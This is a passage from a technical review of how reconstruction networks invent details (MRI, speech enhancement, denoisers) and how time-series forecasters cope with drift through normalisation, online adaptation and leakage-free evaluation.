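Iagaru and colleagues offer two ways to assess hallucinations without the true signal. One searches a collection of known signals for those whose simulated measurements lie within ε of y. The largest distance between any two of these matches estimates the diameter of the set of all matching signals, and half of it is a lower limit on the worst-case error of any decoder. The estimate approaches the true diameter from below as the collection grows, provided that sampling can reach every part of M. A small estimate from a limited collection is therefore only weak evidence that the worst-case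 error is small. If no signal in the collection matches, the method gives no result.

The other method examines one detail in one reconstruction and requires a known, linear f. The user first checks that the reconstruction is realistic and consistent. They then take a detail of interest from another signal, remove the part that the instrument would register, and blend the rest into the reconstruction. If the result is still realistic but has a different meaning, the user can't tell from the measurement which version is correct. If removing the visible part ruins the detail, a consistent decoder can't have invented or missed it. In the logger example, a change of +8 °C in the first hour and −8 °C in the second doesn't affect the average, so none of it is removed. A change of +8 °C in the first hour alone is reduced to +4 °C in the first hour and −4 °C in the second.

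To test the theory, Iagaru and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 12 × 12 pixels and trained networks to restore them. They withheld the digits 1, 3 and 4 from training, trained one network at each of three noise levels, one of them zero, and inspected 100 test reconstructions from each by eye. Without noise, the results were almost perfect, even on the withheld digits. No two images in the collection had identical small versions, so the kernel size was zero. With noise, some outputs showed a different digit, and this happened more often at the higher of the two nonzero noise levels.

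In one case, the network reconstructed a 4 as a 9. Iagaru and colleagues simulated 50 noisy measurements of that false 9, and the network reconstructed a 9 from them, as the theory predicts. The training data for all three networks omitted the same digits, so the experiment can't separate the effect of withholding digits from that of noise. The noiseless network's success does suggest that unfamiliar shapes cause little trouble as long as the measurement determines the answer.

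The search through known signals failed on brain scans. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures an image's spatial frequencies, and an accelerated scan saves time by skipping many of them. Among more than 16,500 image slices, no two simulated measurements at eightfold acceleration were close enough for noise to explain the difference. Pasting in details worked better. Iagaru and colleagues added and removed blood vessels and inserted a cyst, and the altered images still looked realistic. A standard reconstruction network left the changes out, so it would have missed a real cyst of that kind. They could not hide a larger mass this way, because part of it showed up in the measurements.

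They also swapped the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space, between scans and kept 1,686 usable pairs of images. The larger of the network's two errors on a pair was usually well above the theoretical minimum, though of the same order of magnitude. For some pairs, it exceeded the distance between the two images. Each pair is a very small sample of the feasible set.

### A clinical comparison of accelerated brain scans

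Hakim and colleagues compared standard brain scans with accelerated ones reconstructed by a commercial product, Deep Resolve Boost. According to the passages that Iagaru and colleagues quote, image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and 95.7% of sequences were at least as good as the standard scans. However, 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter, and existing artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. Anatomical boundaries were less clear in the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum.

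In two patients, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease. Other images from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D ones, confirmed no lesions there. The 84.8% figure includes artefacts of any kind, not just invented lesions, and some may come from the shorter scan rather than the network. Still, the high quality ratings gave little indication of the artefacts.

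*Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences* similarly found that two raters generally judged the network's images of the eye socket sharper than the standard reconstructions, but their confidence in detecting abnormalities did not differ between the two. Haller (2025) warns in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* that very high acceleration can create false lesions or make real ones disappear.

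### Speech with the wrong words

According to *ArtiFree* (2025), speech enhancement networks that directly predict the clean signal mainly distort or suppress speech when they fail, while diffusion models can add new content. *PASE* (2025) distinguishes linguistic hallucinations, which change what someone said, from acoustic ones, which change the speaker's characteristics. It adds that researchers mostly test for these errors in mild noise, where the models tend to be reliable.

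Some recent speech enhancers use a language model. An encoder turns the noisy recording into a series of numbers, the language model uses them to predict a sequence of codes for clean sound, and a decoder turns the codes into audio. If the noise corrupts the encoding, the model relies more on which sounds usually follow one another and can produce fluent speech with the wrong words.

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Linguistic Hallucination in LM-Based Speech Enhancement via Noise-Invariant Acoustic-Semantic Distillation*, measured linguistic hallucination on 913 recordings. In their harder test, the noise had from about a third to three times the power of the speech. They transcribed the enhanced speech with a speech recogniser and calculated the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. They also used an automatic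 estimate of naturalness, meaning how listeners would rate the sound.

| Recording | Word error rate | Naturalness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean speech | 2.07% | 3.47 |
| Noisy speech, unprocessed | 12.0% | 1.47 |
| BSRNN, direct prediction | 10.0% | 3.18 |
| SenSE, generative | 10.0% | 3.93 |
| UniSE, language model | 33.6% | 4.01 |
| LLaSE-G1, language model | 34.9% | 2.75 |
| L3-SE, language model | 7.13% | 3.67 |

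UniSE nearly tripled the recogniser's errors, even though its output scored as more natural than the clean speech. The word error rate also counts omissions and the recogniser's own mistakes, so not all of the increase is invented speech. SenSE's output also scored high on naturalness but led to fewer errors than the unprocessed recording, so not all generative models fail in this way.

Wang and colleagues trained the encoder of their own system, L3-SE, to produce the same numbers from noisy speech as other networks produce from clean speech. In a separate comparison, this training cut the word error rate from 26.2% to 7.71%, while one automatic quality score stayed at 3.19. The result supports their explanation that unreliable encodings cause the errors. However, L3-SE had an advantage over its rivals because the test recordings were mixed by the same procedure as its training data, though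 with noise from a different collection.

Automatic quality scores can be high even when speech is unintelligible. *Are These Even Words?* (2025) had a diffusion model generate speech with no input recording. The output was complete gibberish, yet it consistently scored well on DistillMOS, an automatic measure of speech quality.

### Feeding a denoiser pure noise

Engineers can run a similar check on a denoiser by giving it a recording of only noise. Any peak, oscillation or word in the output is then invented, and the share of outputs with such details is a false-detail rate.

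The size of an invented detail depends heavily on whether the training data included empty recordings. Suppose every clean 24-hour window in training had a spike of 4 °C in one random hour, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1 °C. In a typical window of pure noise, the highest reading is about 1.95 °C above the usual level. The best denoiser for the training data assigns a probability of about 78% to a spike in that hour and returns a peak of 3.1 °C. If half the training windows had been flat, the probability of a spike anywhere in the window would be about 4%, and the peak would shrink to 0.13 °C.

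Shang and Fuchs (2026), in *Fast Single Nitrogen-Vacancy Center Ramsey Characterization using a Physics-Informed Neural Network*, built a denoiser for measurements of single defects in diamond. Weak oscillations in the light from such a defect indicate nearby carbon-13 nuclei, so an invented oscillation could be mistaken for a sign of one. The researchers pretrained the network on simulated signals and fine-tuned small added layers on real ones. On held-out measurements of three defects, the median error was 0.44 to 0.67 times the raw noise.

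That score measures average accuracy on defects that produce a signal, so it can't be used to measure the rate of invented oscillations. In pretraining, Shang and Fuchs also scaled each example by the range of its clean signal. A flat signal has a range of zero, so adding empty examples would require a different scaling rule.

Passing a pure-noise test is limited evidence that a denoiser doesn't invent details, because it can return silence for noise alone and still replace one word with another in speech. A stricter control keeps the ordinary signal and removes only the detail of interest. For the diamond sensor, that could be a simulated measurement with the main oscillation but no carbon-13 nucleus nearby.

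### Agreement among sampled reconstructions

A generative model can produce many reconstructions of the same measurement, and some researchers use the spread among them as a warning. For example, a lesion that appears in only half of the samples is doubtful. Theory partly supports this, because the proof that consistent decoders must invent details applies only when their outputs are close together. A model that produced every reconstruction in the feasible set would show how ambiguous the measurement is.

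However, the samples come from the distribution the model learned. For a stored average of 60.2, a model trained on nine rising patterns for every falling one has a 35% chance of drawing ten rising patterns in a row. If its training data contained only rising patterns, all its samples would rise, even when the true temperature fell. If the worn bearing swings from 54 to 66 °C, the samples may differ without any of them matching the true temperatures.

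Iagaru and colleagues encountered the last of these problems with a diffusion model that sharpens satellite images. They altered an image's details in ways that hardly affected its low-resolution version, treated the altered image as the truth, and sampled 11 reconstructions from the model. The reconstructions could contain various details, none of which matched the true ones. A wide spread across samples is therefore good evidence that a detail is uncertain, but a narrow spread is much weaker evidence that the detail is real. Calibrating the spread on past examples with known answers, as conformal methods do, helps only if the new data resemble those examples.

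To rely less on the learned distribution, Liang and colleagues blend a network's output with that of a Gaussian filter, which averages neighbouring pixels and so loses sharpness but adds almost no invented detail. A second network estimates how reliable the denoiser is in each block of 8 × 8 pixels. On images or noise unlike the training data, the filter alone sometimes did better than the network, and a blend could do better than either. On familiar data, the network alone was almost always best, so blending for safety usually reduces accuracy there.

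## How forecasters absorb drift through normalisation and adaptation

Engineers have more ways to correct for drift in a forecaster than in a denoiser, because a forecaster receives the values it tried to predict after a delay, while a denoiser in service never receives the clean signal. They can rescale each input window so that a new level or scale does not affect the network, and they can keep updating the model as outcomes arrive.

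### Reversible instance normalisation

In 2022, Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, proposed a rescaling method usually shortened to RevIN. *NoRIN* (2026) describes it as nearly universal in modern forecasting networks. *Noise or Signal?* (2025) breaks it into four steps:

1. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the context window.
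2. Subtract μ from every value and divide by σ.
3. Run the network on the result, which gives a forecast in normalised units.
4. Multiply that forecast by σ and add μ.

The original method also has a learnable scale α and offset β. The network receives α(x − μ)/σ + β, and step 4 begins by undoing α and β. Both are fixed after training and are the same for every window.

A window of three bearing temperatures, 58, 60 and 62 °C, has a mean μ of 60 and a standard deviation σ of 2, so the network receives −1, 0 and 1. If it outputs 0.5, the forecast is 60 + 2 × 0.5 = 61 °C. Adding 100 to each reading raises μ to 160 but leaves σ at 2, so the network receives the same inputs and the forecast rises by 100 to 161 °C. Doubling the original readings gives a μ of 120 and a σ of 4, and the forecast doubles to 122 °C.

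This property is affine equivariance, and it holds for any window. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, prove it for every forecaster of the form

f(x) = s(x) · g(z) + m(x), where z = (x − m(x)) / s(x)

Here m and s are the window's mean and standard deviation, s is above zero, and g is any function at all. Multiply every value in the window by a positive number a, then add b. The mean m becomes am + b and the standard deviation s becomes as. Subtracting the new mean and dividing by the new standard deviation cancels both a and b, so z and g(z) stay the same. Step 4 then gives

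as · g(z) + (am + b) = a · [s · g(z) + m] + b

The square bracket holds the original forecast, so the new forecast is a times the old one plus b.

The learnable α and β don't affect the proof, because they count as part of g. The proof also doesn't depend on how g was trained, so the property holds at levels far outside the training data. If a shift adds b to both the window and the outcomes, the forecast errors stay the same. If it multiplies both by a, the absolute errors are multiplied by a and the squared errors by a².

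Bishi and colleagues also checked two released foundation models. Doubling a real window doubled Chronos-2's forecasts bit for bit. Adding 1,000 to the window changed the model's mean absolute error by 0.78%, which they attribute to low-precision arithmetic. For TimesFM 2.5, the largest relative deviation was below two in ten million.

The proof requires s to be above zero, which is not the case when a sensor is stuck. Software usually adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. With this constant, shifts in level still pass through exactly, but the scaling property becomes approximate for nearly flat windows. Berthelier and colleagues removed constant windows from their data because they produced exploding values.

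A single bad reading can also distort the normalisation. If a day of hourly readings around 60 °C contains one false value of 200 °C, the mean rises by almost 6 °C and the standard deviation σ rises from 2 to about 29. After normalisation, ordinary swings are about a fourteenth of their usual size. *NoRIN* cites an analysis in which robust statistics, such as the median and the median absolute deviation, prevented catastrophic failures on data with extreme values. Shifting or rescaling the data changes these two statistics in the same way as the mean and standard deviation, so the proof still holds.

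Normalisation also takes time to absorb a jump, since the window at first contains mostly old readings. Consider again the simple forecaster that subtracts its window's mean and expects each hour's departure from it to be 0.9 times the last. If the temperature jumps by 10 °C, then k hours later a forecast for h hours ahead is too low by

10 · (1 − k/L) · (1 − 0.9ʰ)

where L is the window length in hours. With a one-week window, the day-ahead forecast is still 7.9 °C too low a day after the jump, and 4.6 °C too low after half a week. A one-day window clears the error within a day, but its mean is noisier. A trained network may do better than this linear rule, because it can respond to the step inside the window.

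### What normalisation cannot absorb

Rescaling the input does not correct concept drift in which the same readings come to precede different values, because windows with the same normalised values always get the same normalised forecast. If the crew fits a stronger cooling fan, readings of 58, 60 and 62 °C that used to precede 61 °C might now precede 57 °C. The model will still forecast 61 °C, which is 4 °C too high, every time this window occurs.

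Removing the level can create errors even without drift, as with the pump that cuts out at 75 °C. Suppose the window 58, 60, 62 leads to 64 °C, while the window 70, 72, 74 triggers the cut-out and leads to 66 °C. Both windows normalise to −1, 0, 1, but the normalised outcomes are 2 and −3. If the two cases are equally common, the output that minimises mean squared error is −0.5. The forecasts are then 59 and 71 °C, each wrong by 5 °C, and more training data would not help. A network that received the raw readings could distinguish the two cases.

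Berthelier and colleagues state the assumption formally. Let x̃ be the normalised form of the window x, and let ỹ be the outcome normalised by the window's mean and standard deviation. The exact distribution of ỹ is p(ỹ | x̃, x), but RevIN replaces it with p(ỹ | x̃). This assumes that once the shape of the window is known, its level and scale add no information about the normalised outcome.

α and β can't learn a typical difference between a window and what follows it, such as a steady upward trend, because step 4 undoes exactly what step 2 added. If outcomes lie δ of the window's standard deviations above its mean, the network itself has to output β + αδ. Berthelier and colleagues tried a version with separate output scales and offsets for each group of users. On artificial data with a constant difference in each group, the error fell by 15% when they set the starting values from the training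 data. The version didn't work on real data, where the differences weren't constant.

### How much each component contributes

The same study, from March 2026, tested the parts of RevIN separately. It used PatchTST, a widely used transformer-based forecaster, on electricity consumption, solar power, road traffic and an artificial dataset. This table extends the earlier electricity comparison to solar power and traffic. It shows mean squared errors on the same task, forecasting a day for new users at later dates. The units differ between datasets, so the errors can only be compared within a row.

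| Dataset | One mean and scale for all data | Each window's own mean and scale | Same, with training loss in normalised units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Solar | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Traffic | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |

The learnable α and β had almost no effect. Computing the training loss in normalised units, before step 4, cut the electricity error by more than a third, even though the final score was in the original units. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that this loss gives small and large consumers equal weight. On traffic, window normalisation increased the error by 12%. The sensors already had similar levels and scales, and normalising their windows moved the training and test distributions further apart.

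The electricity result mixes two kinds of shift, because both the customers and the dates in the test set were new. For customers in the training data, normalisation reduced the error at later dates from 20.56 to 8.52, a factor of 2.4, compared with a factor of 25 for new customers. The comparison is rough because the two customer groups differ, but much of the benefit seems to come from handling customers of different sizes rather than drift over time.

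Berthelier and colleagues conclude that normalising the input and training in normalised units both matter, but that the learnable layer is unnecessary. They also conclude that the method does not solve the problem of changes in p(y|x). They tested only one network design and didn't tune it for each dataset, so the exact margins may not carry over to other forecasters.

### Predicting the future level and scale

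Several later methods drop the assumption that the next values will share the window's mean and scale. Dish-TS uses one network to compute the level and scale to remove from the input, and another to compute the level and scale to restore to the forecast. SAN cuts the window into slices, normalises each one, and predicts the statistics of future slices from those of past slices. FAN normalises the dominant frequencies, which helps when a seasonal pattern changes. Non-stationary Transformers normalise the window but feed its mean and standard deviation back into the network's attention layers.

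These methods can represent a trend towards a new level, and some can account for a ceiling. However, they predict the statistics with a network fitted to past data, and that network can also be wrong after a shift. The equivariance proof no longer applies automatically, because the learned statistics need not change by b when the window shifts by b. Berthelier and colleagues find that the existing variants are incomplete, tied to one type of model or dependent on complicated training, and that none has replaced RevIN.

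### Updating a forecaster in service

Changes in p(y|x) show up only in outcomes, so correcting for them requires feedback. Online learning and test-time adaptation usually get this feedback from the errors of earlier forecasts. Online learning keeps updating the forecaster's own parameters as data arrive, while test-time adaptation usually freezes the trained forecaster and updates a small adapter that corrects its inputs, its outputs or both.

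That signal always arrives late, because the complete outcome of an H-step forecast made at time t is known only at t + H. At time t, the newest complete example is the forecast made at t − H (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Unmix Drift*). For day-ahead forecasts, a model running at noon on Tuesday can learn from complete examples up to the forecast made at noon on Monday. If the plant needs another day to verify its readings, the newest complete example is the forecast made at noon on Sunday.

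Early methods did not account for the delay before a forecast's full outcome is known. FSNet, introduced in *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2022), combines rapid updates with a memory of recurring patterns. OneNet (2023) combines two forecasters and adjusts the weight given to each based on recent errors. In the standard tests of both methods, each update used the full outcome of the forecast made one step earlier. For a 24-step forecast, 23 of the 24 values in that outcome were still in the future, so the model trained on 23 of the 24 values it had to predict next.

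Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, use the term information leakage for updating a forecaster on values it is then scored on. Leakage can make useless updates look helpful even without any drift. If hourly readings vary independently around 60 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the best forecast is always 60 °C, with a mean squared error of 4. A forecaster that predicts the average of the last 24 observed readings has an error of 4.17, so following recent data makes it slightly worse. If it instead predicts the average of the previous forecast's 24 target values, 23 of which it is about to be scored on, its error is 3.85, lower than that of the best forecast.

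Zhao and Shen (2024), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect on real data. They updated the same models either with the outcome of the previous step's forecast, which would not yet be available in practice, or with the latest complete outcome. The errors below are for 24-step forecasts on ETTh2, a dataset of hourly measurements from an electricity transformer.

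| Model | Error with leaked outcomes | Error with observed outcomes only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OneNet | 0.532 | 2.965 |
| FSNet | 0.687 | 3.079 |
| PatchTST | 1.664 | 2.092 |

The ranking changes completely, with OneNet the best model with leakage and PatchTST the best without it. Across all three models and five datasets, errors without leakage were on average 107% higher. Zhao and Shen attribute the gap to concept drift during the delay, but some of it must come from the leaked values themselves, because a gap also appears in the driftless example above. The 107% figure therefore overstates how much the data changed within one horizon. *Act Now* (2024) similarly found that online updates may make forecasts worse once the leakage is removed.

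Zhao and Shen's method, Proceed, is designed to compensate for the delay. It compares the current window with the latest complete example and uses the difference to adjust the model's parameters before forecasting. They trained it on shuffled historical data, which imitates many kinds of drift. Proceed reduced the average error of several forecasters by 21.9%. Unmix Drift makes the comparison separately for several learned components of the data, and had a lower squared error than Proceed in 44 of 45 settings.

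Both methods can react to a change in the inputs before any outcome arrives. Unmix Drift compares the last L readings with the last L + H, so it cannot detect a change such as a new cooling fan until the change affects those readings.

### Small adapters around a frozen model

TAFAS, the first test-time adaptation method designed for forecasting, places one correction module before the frozen model and another after it. When the first few actual values in the forecast period arrive, TAFAS compares them with the prediction, updates the modules and revises the rest of that forecast. It also updates the modules using complete outcomes. PETSA uses smaller modules, DynaTTA sets the update speed according to an estimate of the shift, and COSA corrects only the output.

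Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, question adapting a model to partly observed outcomes. Once the first values arrive, they are also in the context window for newer forecasts. The study compared TAFAS's revised forecasts with new forecasts for the same hours, made from later windows, and found that the new ones were generally at least as accurate. Users could therefore get much of the benefit by running the model again.

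They also point out that COSA learns from the outcomes of one batch of forecasts before predicting the next. If the horizon is long compared with the batch, the outcomes of the two batches overlap. With batches of 24 and a horizon of 96, for example, 95 of the 96 values in the next batch's first forecast would already have served as training targets. By contrast, *Training on the Future* (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, 2026) describes COSA's original evaluation as free of leakage.

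Wang and colleagues propose updating only on batches whose outcomes are all complete. Waiting for the whole batch adds to the delay. With a batch size of 97, the most common in their tests, and a horizon of 96, a batch's outcomes are all available 192 steps after its first forecast, or eight days on hourly data.

Dropping the unfinished outcomes usually made little difference to TAFAS. On ETTh1, another set of hourly transformer data, its error for a linear forecaster at a horizon of 96 was 0.4618 with them and 0.4617 without. In some cases, dropping them reduced accuracy. On exchange rates, with PatchTST and a horizon of 336, the error rose from 0.281 to 0.305 but stayed below the frozen model's 0.338.

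Wang and colleagues' adapter, FAC, splits the input and the forecast into frequencies and learns a correction for each. For a horizon of 96 on the electricity transformer data, it has 2,758 adjustable parameters, compared with 130,382 for the standard version of TAFAS. They tested FAC on six datasets with five forecasters. With PatchTST on ETTm1, which has a reading every 15 minutes, it reduced the error from 0.404 to 0.353, or 13%. With a linear forecaster on ETTh1, it reduced the error by 3%. All three adapters in the comparison generally improved on the frozen model, but the tests did not include simple baselines such as repeating the last value.

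Fentazi and colleagues did include them, in October 2026. They ran the published code of TAFAS, COSA, PETSA and DynaTTA on five datasets and made sure that no update used a value before it had arrived. The adapters could still learn from the part of an unfinished outcome that was already known. Each series provided 25% of its data for training and 70% for the test, and the forecasts covered 24 steps. These are the mean squared errors when each outcome became available as soon as it was complete:

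| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen PatchTST | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.807 | 0.412 |
| COSA | 1.024 | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.525 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 | 0.787 | 6.622 | 0.460 |
| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 1.488 | 0.697 | 5.456 | not run |
| ELF-mix | 0.562 | 1.065 | 0.610 | not run | not run |
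| Repeat last value | 1.801 | 1.120 | 1.043 | 71.836 | 2.574 |
| Repeat last season | 0.963 | 1.484 | 1.768 | 6.456 | 0.783 |

ELF-mix is a simple alternative that combines the frozen model with a linear forecaster continually refitted to the data, weighting the two by their recent errors. It beat all four published adapters on ETTm1. On the other datasets, the largest statistically significant gain of any published adapter over its frozen model was 0.5%, for TAFAS on traffic. On ETTh2, none of the four did better than repeating the last value.

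The leakage also explains some earlier optimism about adaptation. One of the simplest adapters adds a running average of past errors to each new forecast. For a linear forecaster on ETTh2, the error without adaptation was 1.29. The adapter seemed to reduce it to 0.78 when it used leaked outcomes, but raised it to 1.42 when it used only outcomes already observed at the time of the forecast.

How engineers train the original model can affect forecast error more than any adapter does. A frozen PatchTST had an error of 119.6 on the electricity dataset when trained with Fentazi and colleagues' own procedure, and 4.76 when trained with the procedure from COSA's published code.

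### When adaptation helps and when it harms

Suppose a new regime shifts all outcomes by the same amount, and an ideal adapter learns the right correction from the first complete outcome. If outcomes arrive after a delay d, forecasts for the first d hours of the regime go uncorrected. When the regime ends after T hours, the adapter keeps applying the now-wrong correction for another d hours. The adapted model is therefore off for 2d hours and the frozen model for T hours, so adaptation reduces the total error only if the regime lasts longer than 2d. For day-ahead forecasts, a 48-hour weekend is the break-even point, and any further delay in processing the data makes adaptation harmful. If the change is permanent, the adapted model is off for only the first d hours.

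Real adapters are slower because they have to average over noise. A running average that gives each new error a weight of 5% needs 45 outcomes after the delay to remove 90% of a constant bias. A larger weight would speed this up but also pass more noise into the forecasts. Fentazi and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls as the delay grows, which makes sense because old feedback does little to justify a large change.

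Adaptation helps most clearly when the frozen model's errors are large and lasting. On ETTm1, the frozen PatchTST did much worse than repeating the last season, and all four adapters reduced the average error. On the electricity dataset, where at least one series jumped to a new level near the start of the test, a frozen linear forecaster had an error of 86.1. A simple filter that corrected its forecasts using recent outcomes reduced the error to 5.7 with a memory of about 100 steps, and to 6.9 with unlimited memory. Some filters with memory lengths between these became unstable, with errors in the thousands.

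On weather data, the same short memory of 100 steps, or about 17 hours, raised the frozen linear forecaster's error from 1.41 to 12.5, while the filter without forgetting reduced it to 0.66. A fast corrector fits a passing episode and then applies that fit to different weather. Feedback can also improve forecasts in one regime but not another. An adapter that Bishi and colleagues prepared on weekday traffic reduced the weekday loss by 13.1% but made weekend forecasts worse.

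Late feedback did the most harm on ETTh2. When outcomes took four days to arrive instead of one, COSA's error rose from 1.73 to 2.13, and it was significantly worse than the frozen model in every run. On ETTm1, COSA unexpectedly improved when the delay doubled. The longer delay also switched off COSA's updates from incomplete outcomes, so the improvement is consistent with Wang and colleagues' doubts about those updates.

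Faulty feedback could do even more damage. Suppose a database stores zeros for a day when the true readings were near 60 °C. A running average with a weight of 5% would then lower the forecasts by about 42 °C, and after a full day of correct data they would still be 12 °C too low. If a thermometer instead reads 10 °C too high, the adapter learns to predict the false readings, so the measured error falls while the forecasts move away from the true temperature. Fentazi and colleagues varied the delay of the outcomes but not their correctness, so their results don't show how real adapters would perform with faulty feedback.

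When a regime recurs, a model can look up similar past cases instead of relearning the regime. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Memory*, warn that similar past windows may have had very different outcomes. Their method relies on the retrieved cases only to the extent that their windows resemble the current one and their outcomes agree. Otherwise, it forecasts mainly from the current readings.

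It also helps to limit how much an adapter can change the forecast. Fentazi and colleagues ran six correction filters with different memories alongside the frozen forecast. Always using the filter with the lowest past error gave an error of 2.75 on ETTh2, because evidence that a filter had started to fail arrived a day late. Taking the median of all seven forecasts reduced the error to 1.17 and needed no feedback about which filter was best. But the median still made forecasts worse with longer delays, when most filters were wrong in the same direction. ELF-mix avoided this by giving more weight to the frozen model as its own recent errors grew. With outcomes four days late on ETTh2, ELF-mix's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the frozen model's.

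## What stress tests reveal about forecasters

The four published adapters helped on ETTm1 but not on ETTh2. Each dataset covers a single period of history, so it can show only how a forecaster handles the changes in that period.

### One history and many easy weeks

Suppose two forecasters predict the pump's temperature for a year that includes one repair. Forecaster A has a squared error of 4 in ordinary weeks and 30 in the week after the repair. Forecaster B has errors of 4.4 and 12. Over the year, A averages 4.50 and B 4.55, so A looks slightly better even though its error after the repair is 2.5 times B's. With two repairs, A would average 5.00 and B 4.69. The ranking depends on how many repairs the test year contained, and a year with one repair provides only one sample of each forecaster's error after a repair.

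In *Noise Titration*, Wang (2026) goes further and calls claims of robustness based on single histories unfalsifiable. Rankings also depend on the choice of datasets. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis in which 46% of the models compared could come first if the right four test datasets were chosen. *It's TIME* (2026) sorts series by seven properties, including stationarity, and ranks models separately for each combination. This keeps results on one kind of series from masking results on another, but each series still has only one recorded future.

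### Benchmark data in the training set

Pretrained models are also difficult to test because their developers collect training data from the same public archives that supply the benchmarks. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 time-series foundation models and found 401 datasets. Only 6% had never been used to train any of the models. ETTh1, for example, is a common test set that was also in Lag-Llama's pretraining data.

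Leakage is direct when the model has trained on the test series itself, and indirect when it has trained on a different series that reflects the same events. For example, a model trained on the German stock index's fall during the pandemic has learned something about the American index in the same weeks.

It is less clear how much leakage improves scores. *GIFT-Eval* (2024) retrained the foundation model Moirai without the benchmark's test data and compared it with the original. The original did better on most of the affected datasets, and its advantage grew with the forecast horizon.

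In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) found a much smaller effect for rain gauges. They compared two sets of daily rainfall windows from 2010 to 2014: 299 that appear, value for value, in the training files of Amazon's original Chronos models, and 300 from nearby gauges that do not. Four Chronos models were slightly less accurate on the windows from the training files. After adjusting for how much rain there was to predict, the study ruled out an advantage of more than about 5% from leakage.

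To find out why the effect was so small, Yang and colleagues planted copies of series in the training data of six models. Moirai showed no effect even after 320 exposures, but the other models forecast a planted series measurably better after between 8 and 80. Each day of the rain records had probably appeared about once in the original Chronos training, so series that recur many times in a training set could have a larger effect. The comparison is also weak evidence about indirect leakage, since both groups of gauges recorded the same storms.

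Testing only on data recorded after a model's release rules out direct leakage but introduces drift. In the same study, rainfall from mid-2024 onwards was easier to forecast than rainfall from 2010 to 2014 at the same type of gauge. This difference was about twice the difference between familiar and unfamiliar gauges, so comparing old and new data would mostly have measured the change in the weather.

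### Series with a known correct forecast

Simulation avoids both problems, because an experimenter can generate as many futures as needed and decide when the process changes. Wang simulates physical and statistical systems, changes their parameters, state or regime at chosen times, and then adds Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation σ to the series. If the system is deterministic, the correct forecast is a Gaussian distribution centred on the true path with standard deviation σ, so the experimenter can check a model's stated uncertainty exactly.

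The study compares Wang's own model, Fern, with released foundation models that receive the last 336 values. The comparison uses mean squared error on 64-step forecasts without added noise. Lorenz and Rössler are chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly. In the double well, random kicks push a particle between two resting positions.

| System | Fern | Chronos-2 | TimesFM 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
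| Lorenz | 1.34 | 54.9 | 61.4 |
| Lorenz, drifting parameter | 4.48 | 46.9 | 48.3 |
| Rössler | 0.024 | 1.04 | 2.13 |
| Rössler, drifting parameter | 0.059 | 11.0 | 31.6 |
| Double well | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Double well, drifting parameter | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.534 |

Fern has a large lead on the chaotic systems partly because it was trained for them and the foundation models were not. Comparing each model's error with and without drift is more informative. On Rössler, a drifting parameter multiplied Chronos-2's error by about 11 and Fern's by 2.5. Wang's explanation is that foundation models mostly look for a similar stretch earlier in the context window and copy what followed it, which stops working when the system's rules change. On Lorenz, Chronos-2's error fell slightly under drift, but it was so large in both cases that the model can't have been following the path closely.

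On Rössler at 192 steps, adding noise with a σ of 1 unexpectedly reduced the squared error of an older model, Chronos-Bolt, from 107.7 to 24.7. Independent noise in the outcomes adds σ² to the expected squared error of any forecast, so Wang's suggestion that noisy outcomes happened to lie closer to the model's blurry forecasts can't fully explain the drop. The result comes from one simulated path and one draw of noise, so it may be a fluke. Otherwise, the noise in the context window must have changed the forecasts themselves.

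Fern's uncertainty estimates also became unreliable at high noise. On the double well, its 90% prediction intervals contained 91% of outcomes at a σ of 0.25 but only 34% at a σ of 2. Over the same increase in noise, the share of forecast steps whose errors passed a test for a Gaussian shape rose from 66% to 94% because the added noise outweighed everything else, so anyone relying on that test alone would have thought the model was improving.

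### Models that look stable because they ignore the signal

A forecaster whose output hardly depends on its input will also hardly react to a shift. Haque, Goudar and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSynth*, show how this can pass for robustness. They generate artificial signals with parameters fitted to real pulse and heart recordings. One family has the form

s(t) = (1 + εt) · sin(2πft + φ) + at

where f is the frequency, φ the starting point in the cycle, ε a slow change in amplitude and a a linear trend. Twelve models, from single-layer linear networks to transformers, learned to forecast the next 10 seconds from the last 5. For this family, the training frequencies lay between 0.85 and 1.10 cycles per second. The test signals came from that band and from two bands on either side, the farthest being 0.35–0.60 and 1.35–1.60.

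Each forecast was scored on the error in its values, the error in its dominant frequency, and its phase error, which measures how far the forecast is ahead of or behind the true signal within the cycle. Without a shift, the mean absolute error averaged over all signal families was 0.081 for the plain linear model and 0.027 for PatchTST. The gap in phase error was wider, at 55.0 for the linear model and 6.8 for PatchTST.

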